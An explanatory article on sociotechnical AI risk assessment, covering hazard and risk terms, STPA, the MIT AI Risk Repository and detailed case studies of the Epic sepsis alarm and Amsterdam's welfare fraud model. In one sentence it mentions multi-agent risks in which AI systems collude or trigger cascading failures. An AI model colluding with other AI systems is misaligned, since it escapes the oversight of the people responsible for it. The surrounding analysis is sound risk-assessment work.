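# Sociotechnical risk assessment for AI systems and why known risks keep changing

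## What sociotechnical risk assessment is and why its results go out of date

Sociotechnical risk assessment is a way of judging how dangerous a technology is by studying it together with the people who use it, the organisations that run it and the rules they work under. The approach began in English coal mines around 1950 and spread to factory design and safety engineering, then to artificial intelligence. The same AI program can be harmless in one office and cause serious harm in another, so testing the program alone cannot show how much harm to expect. Because the danger also depends on users, organisations and rules, it changes when they do. An assessment may therefore be wrong within months, even if the software has stayed the same.

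### The basic terms

Suppose office workers use a chatbot to write business letters. Somebody asks it for a polite email in the name of a building supplier, telling a small firm that the supplier has changed banks and wants the next invoice paid into its new account. A clerk at the firm believes the email and sends $50,000 to a thief.

The lost $50,000 is a *harm*, meaning damage that has happened to people, institutions or the environment. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm if other conditions also hold. Here the hazard is that a stranger can produce, at almost no cost, an email that looks just like the supplier's. This causes harm only if the thief also knows who supplies the firm, the clerk pays without telephoning to check, and the bank lets the payment through. *Risk* is the probability of a harmful event combined with its severity, which here means how many such thefts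 to expect each year and how much money each would take. People often say "fake invoices are a risk" when they mean a hazard. The difference matters because a firm that makes its clerks telephone the supplier reduces the risk but doesn't change the hazard.

The *AI model* is the trained program that turns the request into text. The *AI system* is the model plus the interface, tools, filters and settings around it. These include the chat window, a filter that refuses some requests, a daily message limit and perhaps a connection to the user's mailbox. One model can be part of many systems, some with the filter and some without.

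*Context of use* means who uses a system, for what purpose, in what organisation and under what rules. Suppose the supplier really has changed banks, and its own secretary types the same request into the same chatbot. The chatbot produces the same email, word for word, but this time it is honest. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by inspecting the text or testing the model, because the difference lies in the *sociotechnical system*, which is the people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce the outcome. In this example, the system includes the thief, the clerk, the firm's payment rules and the bank as well as the chatbot.

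The standard American reference for these ideas is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations that build or use AI. NIST calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature" and explains that risks can emerge from a system's technical features combined with how people use it, who operates it, which other AI systems it interacts with and its social setting. The opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk as a measure that combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences, which may be good as well as bad.

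Two points NIST makes in that chapter apply directly to the invoice. The first is that the people who may be harmed are not always users of the system, and the firm that lost its money never opened the chatbot. The second is that developers and the organisations that deploy their models can see different risks, and deployers may not notice when their own use introduces a risk the developer did not anticipate.

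### From coal mines to whole systems

The word "socio-technical" comes from research on coal mining. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London studied miners whose pits had switched to the "longwall" method. Previously, a small group of men worked a short stretch of the coal face, did every part of the job and decided among themselves how to do it. The longwall method put machinery along one long face and divided the work into single tasks for separate shifts. According to Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, the machines should have raised output per worker substantially, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled out the gain.

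Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, traced the trouble to the loss of the small self-organising group, on which both safety and output had depended. They proposed designing the machinery and the organisation of work together, with neither subordinate to the other. They also noticed that factory methods, which assume stable conditions, worked badly underground, where conditions kept changing, often unpredictably. This matters for anyone who tests AI in a laboratory.

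In the 1951 study, the machines and the work organisation changed together, which makes it hard to say which of them caused the damage. Later Tavistock work resolved much of this problem. In *Socio-Technical Approach*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues studied pits in North West Durham that used a variety of mining methods at different levels of mechanisation. Some of their comparisons were between coal faces with the same equipment but different work organisation. In "composite" working, every man had several skills, the team moved on to the next task as soon as one was finished, and all shared equally in one pay note. The composite teams did better than the conventional ones. Because the equipment was the same, this comparison gives much stronger evidence than the 1951 study did that work organisation affects results.

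Safety engineers reached a similar view from a different starting point. Traditionally, they asked how each part of a machine might fail and how often, then combined the answers. This works well when accidents begin with a broken part. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that complex systems also have accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. She makes the argument most fully in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs set off a brief signal in the touchdown sensors as they unfolded, and the software treated this as contact with the ground and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Such signals were a known quirk of the sensors, and the software ran as programmed.

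For Leveson, safety is a property of the whole system, and assessing it means studying who or what keeps the system within safe limits and whether they have the information to do so. Engineers do this with hazard analysis, which starts from the outcome to avoid and works back to the conditions that would allow it. The fake invoice fits her account. The chatbot wrote a good letter, the mail server delivered it, the clerk followed the firm's payment rule and the bank moved the money as instructed, so an inspector who checked each part separately would find no fault.

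*The Missing Variable* (2025) applies this tradition to AI. It takes five attributes of sociotechnical systems from a 2024 textbook (interdependence, complexity, emergence, non-linearity and adaptability) and compares AI-enabled systems against them. Adaptability probably matters most to how long an assessment stays accurate, because people and organisations respond to new safeguards. Thieves and banks both change their behaviour when a better alarm is installed, whereas a broken valve does not.

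### What an assessment needs to deserve the name

The word "sociotechnical" has become popular, and several researchers complain that it now means very little. Chen and Metcalf, writing in May 2024 for the research institute Data & Society, found that official documents sometimes leave it undefined or define it as the interaction between technology and society, which is accurate but uninformative. Worse, in their view, some technologists use it to dismiss social problems as someone else's job. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also complains that the word has become fashionable and lost much of its original meaning. It adds that well-known documentation tools, such as the "model cards" that developers publish to describe a model, encourage attention to context but are still limited to text and tables. It proposes mapping how an evaluation relates to both the model and the social setting, so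 that people can see and dispute hidden assumptions. Despite the word's popularity, many evaluations still look only or mainly at the technical side, according to *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026).

Chen and Metcalf propose starting by asking what systems surround the technology, what problem it can actually solve, and what inequalities of power are involved.

Their example for the second question is a phone app. In 2016 US lawmakers required home care aides paid through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to log their visits and activities electronically while the app tracked their location. Policymakers wanted less fraud, and vendors promised less wasted time. But much of an aide's work does not divide into discrete tasks, and aides felt burdened and watched by software that made little sense in their jobs. Accurate location tracking would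 not have solved these problems, because inaccuracy did not cause them.

A harsher example of the question about power comes from OpenAI's effort to stop a chatbot from producing abusive text. OpenAI needed labelled examples of such text, so it contracted with a firm in Kenya whose poorly paid workers read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. The product became safer for users, but the harm moved to these workers. An assessment that covered only users would have recorded a clear improvement and missed the harm to the workers.

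These demands can be turned into a fairly strict standard, and a paragraph on "societal impact" at the end of a technical report meets no part of it. To count as sociotechnical, an assessment must cover the operators and the people affected as well as the software, and trace at least one path from hazard to harm, including the human steps. It needs evidence of how people behave with the system in ordinary use, which neither testing the model's abilities nor deliberately trying to break it can supply. It should name who would bear the harm and who could prevent it. It should also state the conditions under which its result holds, so that later readers can tell when to repeat the assessment. Chen and Metcalf's questions don't include this last requirement, but it follows from them, because a result that depends on the surroundings is incomplete without a description of them.

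An assessment that followed every connection could go on forever, so where to draw the boundary is always partly a judgement. Tracing how the harm came about helps with that decision. In the invoice case, the firm's payment rule belongs inside the boundary because a different rule would have saved the money. Factors that played no part in the loss, such as the clerk's commute, belong outside it.

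### Five things that change a risk

The model's abilities are the obvious source of change. A newer model may write the supplier's email in a language the older one handled badly, or copy the supplier's manner from three old letters. Performance can also decline without anyone altering the model, because the cases it is used on have come to differ from those it was trained on. NIST lists changing data among the features that distinguish AI risks from those of ordinary software.

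Cost and availability are separate from ability, although people often treat them as part of it. If a model's price drops by nine tenths, or a comparable model appears that anyone can download and run without a filter, more people can afford to send ten thousand tailored emails, even though every test score stays the same.

The people who use a system, and their reasons for using it, can also change. A letter-writing tool may come to be used for debt collection, or by teenagers. Use can also spread quickly. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) cited census data showing that AI use across US industries rose from 3.7% to 5.45% between September 2023 and February 2024, an increase of almost half from a low base. Each new group of users brings purposes and habits that earlier testers could not observe.

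The surroundings include defences, institutions, law and norms. A bank may start to compare the name on an account with the name of the payee. A court may decide that banks must refund victims, which gives the banks a reason to check more carefully. A government may close the police unit that used to recover the money. NIST expects an organisation's tolerance for risk to change as policies and norms change, so a level of loss that everyone accepted last year can become unacceptable even if it hasn't grown.

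Finally, assessors may learn more or become able to measure something they could not measure before. This changes their estimate of the risk but not the risk itself, and the two kinds of change are easy to confuse. NIST warns that failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

A worked example shows how some of these combine. All its numbers are invented. The expected yearly loss from fake invoices is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss:

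yearly loss = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose thieves make 1,000 attempts a year in some region, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That makes 20 thefts and a loss of $1 million a year. AI tools then become cheaper and better, so attempts triple and the success rate rises to 3%. Later, banks improve their checks and halve the success rate.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Thefts | Yearly loss |
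|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $1 million |
| Cheaper and better AI tools | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | $4.5 million |
| Same tools, better bank checks | 3,000 | 1.5% | 45 | $2.25 million |

The loss in the middle row is four and a half times the loss at the start, mostly because volume grew. A laboratory that tested only how convincing the emails are would have found the success rate rising from 2% to 3% and predicted a loss of $1.5 million. In the bottom row the loss falls by half although the AI has not changed, so an earlier estimate of $4.5 million, correct at the time, is now twice the actual loss. The region still loses more than twice as much as at the start, but anyone who tracked only the success rate would conclude that things had improved, because each email is now less likely to succeed (1.5% against 2%).

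The formula is crude. It treats its three factors as independent when they are not. If thieves respond to the better checks by sending 6,000 emails instead of 3,000, the loss returns to $4.5 million. Averaging also hides how the losses are distributed, since 45 firms losing $50,000 each and one hospital losing $2.25 million give the same total. Serious quantitative risk models break the path into more steps and use ranges instead of single numbers.

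Measurement can also distort estimates of risk. Suppose victims report only 15 of the 45 thefts because they are embarrassed, so the official loss is $750,000. If a new law then requires every firm to report, the official loss triples even though fraud has not increased.

### Acting early, and keeping the list of risks up to date

Assessing a technology thoroughly and fixing its problems before it spreads tends to fail, for reasons David Collingridge explained in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In what is now called Collingridge's dilemma, a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can foresee its effects well because they depend on wide use. Once wide use has revealed the effects, people and firms have built their routines around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. When the letter-writing chatbot launched, for example, there were no fraud figures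 to consult, and by the time the banks have three years of figures, half the offices in the region write their letters with it.

The dilemma is real, but the arithmetic above suggests that it is less absolute than it sounds, because the banks halved the loss without any change to the chatbot. Even when a technology has become hard to alter, some of the rules and routines around it may be easier to change, and an assessor who has studied the whole system knows which ones. However, the banks pay for a problem that others helped to create, and they may well refuse. It also helps to collect evidence from the day of release, which shortens the period of ignorance but does not eliminate it.

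Assessors face this ignorance even in the first step of their work, listing what might go wrong. The best record of how such lists change is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that collects risks from existing classifications. To build the first version, the team went through about 17,000 records and kept 43 documents. That version appeared in August 2024 with about 770 categories of risk, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). New versions followed in December 2024, April 2025 and December 2025. By March 2026, when Slattery, Saeri and colleagues published *The AI risk repository* (2026), the database held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Even a team devoted to the task struggled to keep up. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) announced an update for every quarter of 2025, but the repository's version history shows only two that year.

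The database counts entries in documents, and many entries describe the same worry in different words, so its growth does not mean that AI became more than twice as dangerous in nineteen months. It gives no probabilities or severities, so in the terms defined above it is mostly a catalogue of hazards and possible harms. It does show how incomplete any one list is. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts the entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from privacy to environmental damage. In the 2025 edition of that paper, which covers 65 documents, no document touched on all 24 subdomains. The fullest covered 19, and the average was 8. An organisation that uses a single published list as its checklist will probably leave out most of the risks that other experts have identified.

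The categories have also changed. Earlier versions had 23 subdomains, and a later version added "multi-agent risks", dangers that arise when several AI systems interact, for instance by colluding or setting off a chain of failures. An assessor using the 2024 list would have found no heading for these risks. Only 5% of the documents in the 2025 edition mentioned them.

The causes that the repository records for AI risks have also changed. At the launch, the technology news site ITPro reported in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* that the source documents attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. In the 2025 edition, Slattery and colleagues put the shares at 41% and 39%. The shares changed because the team added documents that framed their subject differently, so they don't show that the causes themselves changed. The share of entries about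 risks that arise after deployment has stayed roughly steady, at about two thirds at first and 62% in 2025. Tests made before release are least useful for these risks.

Lists of risks can also shrink for reasons unrelated to evidence. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to revise its framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The revision is still in progress. The MIT repository keeps misinformation as one of its seven domains and environmental harm as a subdomain, so two organisations that each follow a respected list may soon be assessing different risks.

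## A hospital sepsis alarm whose reliability changed with its setting

A hospital can learn from a published list of AI risks that a medical alarm may miss patients or go off too often, but not how often this will happen on its own wards. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that hundreds of American hospitals have used, is a good example. Researchers have tested it many times, with results that range from no better than chance to fairly good. Much of the variation comes from which patients they tested it on and which of its predictions they counted.

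### What the alarm predicts and who acts on it

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) attributes about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States to sepsis and links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, but it is hard to notice because its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many less dangerous conditions.

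Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018. Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression, a formula that weights many entries in the record (age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines, procedures), adds them up and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. "Penalised" means that training keeps the weights small so that the formula doesn't fit chance patterns in the training data. The score is meant as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The software recalculates it every 15 to 20 minutes.

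When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. A nurse must then examine the patient and, if worried, call a doctor, who decides whether to order blood tests, antibiotics and fluids. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, adds some pressure by measuring whether hospitals complete a set "bundle" of these steps within three and six hours.

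### The 2021 test in Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals had installed the alarm before anyone outside Epic published a large test of it. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). An external validation compares a finished model's predictions with what happened to patients whose records were not used to train it. The Michigan team used 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

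Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

The AUC describes how well a model ranks patients, whatever the threshold. What nurses experience depends on the threshold too, and Michigan had set its own at 6. The published totals give this breakdown:

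| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm went off in 18% of hospital stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so a nurse who examined every flagged patient once would see about eight for each one with sepsis. The alarm added little for most of the 843 sepsis patients it caught, because staff had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of them.

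Epic's own figures, listed in a presentation for the Ohio Hospital Association (2021), looked better. In a data set of 405,000 patient encounters, 16% of alerts were right, and 97% of the patients without an alert did not have sepsis. The 97% is less impressive than it sounds. Most patients don't have sepsis, so an alarm that never went off would have scored 93% on the same measure at Michigan.

Epic and the University of Michigan had defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic relied on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. Michigan used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but he objected that it had predicted "sepsis that was recognized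 by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians", which is of little help with the cases that clinicians miss.

Epic replied that Michigan had set the threshold too low (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). This isn't persuasive, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases the alarm already missed, and the AUC would still have been 0.63. Michigan's threshold was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

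### When the patients changed

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan turned off the sepsis alerts because nurses reported getting far too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' reports by counting alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, using Michigan's threshold and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

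The share of patients who set off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Over the same period, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery. The number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, and passed 1,500 two weeks later.

This is distribution shift, a change in the cases a model meets compared with those it was trained or tested on. Here, the wards had fewer healthier patients and more patients with high scores, and a rough calculation separates the two effects. If none of the 3,525 patients no longer on the wards would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would come to 14%. The loss of healthier patients can therefore explain less than half of the rise from 9% to 21%. The rest requires more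 patients with high scores, most likely people with COVID-19, whose fever, fast breathing and failing organs resemble bacterial sepsis in a medical record.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study can't show that the model got worse. Some of the new alerts may well have been correct, since viruses can also cause sepsis. But Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection. So a correct alert could still trigger the wrong response, and an accuracy test would have counted it as a success.

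Moving a model to another hospital is also a distribution shift, and a more common one than a pandemic. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (University of Michigan) reports that, across nine hospitals, the alarm did worse where sepsis was more frequent and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024) tested the alarm in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases with a median warning time of zero minutes.

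Such studies are hard to compare because each uses its own definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running version 1 in the background at four health systems and judging it by the same definition and method at each. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. Version 1 has fixed weights, so the difference almost certainly came from the patients and from how each hospital treats them and keeps its records.

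### Predictions that arrive after the doctor's suspicion

A medical record includes what doctors have done as well as the patient's condition. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order goes into the record, and version 1 used antibiotics as an input. If the score rises because of that order, it may be accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the alarm's accuracy came from late predictions. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For these stays, they noted when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. They then calculated the same statistics three times, discarding more of the late predictions each time.

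| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered any of the tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had acted before the patient met the formal criteria. For a hospital that wants early warning, the relevant result is therefore the bottom row, where the model ranked patients no better than chance.

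Using doctors' orders as inputs probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since any model should do worse early in a stay, when there is less information. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no treatment data. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they discarded the same predictions. On this rough comparison, predicting early might alone account for 0.09 of the 0.15 drop in the AUC of Epic's model. The study covers one medical centre and didn't establish exactly which inputs were responsible.

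The formal definitions of sepsis add to the problem, because a model could predict several hours ahead that a patient will meet one and still be too late to help. In a survey for *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition many models train on.

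### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had already tried automatic alerts for patients whose condition was worsening, but staff got tired of them and patients did no better. When Duke began a new sepsis project in 2016, the team therefore designed the staff's work and the model at the same time. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes this process in detail.

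The result, Sepsis Watch, went live in the emergency department in November 2018. Its model is a neural network that updates each patient's risk every hour. The output goes to nurses on the hospital's rapid response team, who already deal with deteriorating patients, rather than directly to the busy emergency staff. A nurse looks through the patients on a tablet or phone and calls the emergency doctor about each one who has sepsis or is at high risk. A patient goes on the treatment list only after the doctor has reviewed the case and agreed. The screen then tracks which items of the three-hour and six-hour bundles are still missing. An early version let nurses "snooze" a patient, which took the patient off the screen for 12 hours. The team removed this option in the next version so that every patient stayed visible.

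After the launch, Duke doubled its compliance with the three-hour bundle, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report*. This is the hospital's own before-and-after figure, and it measures whether staff completed the steps, not whether fewer patients died. Medicare was moving towards publishing hospitals' compliance rates at the time, so Duke had reason to improve even without the software.

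Even if Sepsis Watch caused the whole improvement, we can't tell from the figure whether the routines made the difference, because Duke introduced them together with the model. Duke's model may simply have been better than Epic's. Wong and colleagues note that the published accuracy of Duke's model is generally higher than even that of Epic's second version. But Duke's model also uses antibiotics and lactate tests as inputs, so some of its warnings presumably come after a doctor already suspects sepsis. Late warnings may have mattered less at Duke because, before the project, patients there often received individual items of the bundle, but staff often failed to complete the follow-up items at three and six hours. Even a late warning can help staff get the second blood test done on time, if somebody is responsible for checking.

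A study at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, gives somewhat better evidence about routines because it used Epic's model. MetroHealth sent the alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors in its emergency department and randomly assigned patients to have the alarm or not. Patients with the alarm got antibiotics sooner. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the study, said in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* that the Michigan researchers had asked how well the model performs, while he had asked what a physician can do with it. Another group that Kamran and colleagues cite found no gain in speed from the same model.

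So a model that ranks patients poorly in one hospital can be useful in another. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist's role together, so it is unclear how much the pharmacists contributed. Sepsis may also be easier to predict in MetroHealth's patients, since version 2 later scored highest there.

### Working STPA on the alarm

Most of these problems emerged only after hospitals had used the alarm on real patients. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding some of them beforehand. Nancy Leveson developed it to turn her whole-system view of accidents into a procedure.

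The analyst begins with the losses, meaning the harms that everyone concerned wants to avoid. For the sepsis alarm, these are death or injury from late treatment, harm from unnecessary treatment, and harm to other patients because staff were busy with false alarms. Next the analyst lists the hazards: a patient is developing sepsis and nobody is treating it, a patient without a bacterial infection is getting antibiotics, or nurses are spending so much time on alerts that other patients wait.

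Then the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back to them. The doctor controls treatment. The nurse controls which patients get the doctor's attention, and the alarm influences where the nurse goes. A hospital committee sets the threshold and can switch the alerts off, and Epic decides how the model works. The information that comes back is often the most revealing part of the diagram. The committee will hear about false alarms because they annoy people, but it is less likely to hear about missed patients because nobody notices an alarm that stays silent. This fits what happened at Michigan, where complaints about too many alerts had an effect in less than a month, but it took a research project to discover that the alarm was missing two thirds of sepsis cases.

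For each action in the diagram, the analyst then asks about four ways in which it could be unsafe, and looks for causes. For the alert, the answers might look like this:

| How the action can be unsafe | On the ward | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | A patient is developing sepsis and no alert appears | Blood results aren't in yet; the threshold is too high for this ward; no doctor has ordered anything, so the record looks healthy |
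| Given when it does harm | An alert leads to antibiotics for a patient with a virus | COVID-19 resembles bacterial sepsis in the record; the nurse has no other routine to follow |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The alert arrives after the doctor has started treatment | The score rises in response to the doctor's own orders |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A patient drops off the screen and then gets worse, or an alert stays up after treatment | A rule hides repeat alerts for some hours; nobody has the job of clearing old ones |

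The same four questions apply to people, such as the committee that can switch the alerts off. The committee may fail to switch them off while nurses are overwhelmed, or may switch them off on a ward that has come to depend on them. It may act weeks late because nobody counts the alerts, or leave them off long after the emergency because nobody has the job of reviewing the decision. The analyst turns each answer into a requirement, for example that someone must compare discharged sepsis patients with the alerts every month and report any cases the alarm missed.

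An accuracy test can't produce a requirement like that, because it doesn't cover committees or a nurse who can't reach the doctor by phone. STPA also needs no patient data, so a hospital could do it before buying anything. But STPA couldn't have produced the figure of 0.63, and without such a figure the hospital wouldn't know how common the silent failures were.

The method takes a lot of work. Five controllers with three actions each and four questions per action already make 60 questions, most with several possible causes. Its results also depend on the analyst. The table above benefits from hindsight, because researchers or nurses have since reported nearly every cause in it. An analyst in 2018 might have thought of late alerts but probably not of a pandemic.

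Finally, STPA gives no probabilities. *The Missing Variable* criticises it for identifying risks without evaluating them, and proposes multiplying the usual risk estimate by a number between 0 and 2 that reflects how well technology, operators and organisation fit together. A number below 1 means the fit reduces the risk, and a number above 1 means a poor fit increases it. The idea is reasonable, but the paper gives no formula for deciding whether, say, poorly trained nurses warrant 1.4 or 1.2, so for now the number would depend on the analyst as much as STPA does.

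### Version 2 and the rules for changing it

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital can adjust the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

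Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat version 1 at every site. When the researchers discarded predictions made after staff had ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures, the AUC at Michigan was still 0.80. Kamran and colleagues had found an AUC of 0.47 there for version 1 on a similar test, although they used a different definition of sepsis and a slightly longer list of orders.

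The burden on nurses has fallen less than these figures suggest. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Unless the hospital silenced repeat alerts, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. A June 2026 preprint from Tufts, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, explains part of the gap. It reports an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counts once, by the highest score of their stay, but 0.62 when every prediction counts separately. Nurses receive the predictions one at a time, so the lower figure is probably closer to their experience.

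Hospitals also still need different thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so a threshold copied from one hospital could work badly at another. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of the sepsis patients met the criteria before that point, and the study had to leave them out.

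The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because the alarm can influence the data researchers use to judge it. The study applied Sepsis-3 by counting a patient as infected only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient's record then makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to version 2, which is reassuring, but version 1 had already been sending alerts at the same hospitals for years. They did not study whether fewer patients died.

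A model that each hospital adjusts is difficult to regulate because regulators traditionally approve a medical device in one fixed form. In December 2022 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one and what results each must achieve, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For a sepsis alarm, a plan might allow yearly retraining on a hospital's own patients, provided that the new version detects at least as many cases as the old one on records not used to train either version.

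These plans exist only for software that counts as a medical device, and sepsis alarms are a borderline case. A 2016 law exempts some software that merely supports a clinician's decision. Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to make sure Sepsis Watch was exempt, but FDA guidance in 2022 listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device.

A change control plan also covers only changes the manufacturer makes. The hospital chooses the threshold, who receives the alerts and how long any silencing period lasts, and it can change all of these without telling the FDA. In the spring of 2020, nurses noticed that something was wrong even though Epic had not altered the model, so a change control plan would not have applied.

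## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, which passed its tests and failed its pilot

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents for fraud in the childcare benefits system. Over six years, officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam began designing its own model for screening welfare applications in 2019, and its officials were determined not to repeat the scandal.

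Much of what outsiders know about the project comes from an investigation by the journalists' group Lighthouse Reports with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the history, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives most of the statistics. Privacy law stopped the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse sent its tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

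### What the model did and how the city checked it

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. The applicant may also wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find real errors more often. People who are overpaid must return the money, so the city also saw early checks as a way to keep them out of debt.

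Smart Check is an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a score by adding up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff can see what raised it. It used 15 pieces, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on for investigation.

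The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some group in the past, the model could learn the same bias. The past cases were also unusual in that more than half were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

*Researchworthiness* (a machine translation of the Dutch for "worth investigating"), the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, describes further safeguards. After the model flagged an application, one employee would check whether it deserved investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. Staff would also get training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all reviewed and approved the project.

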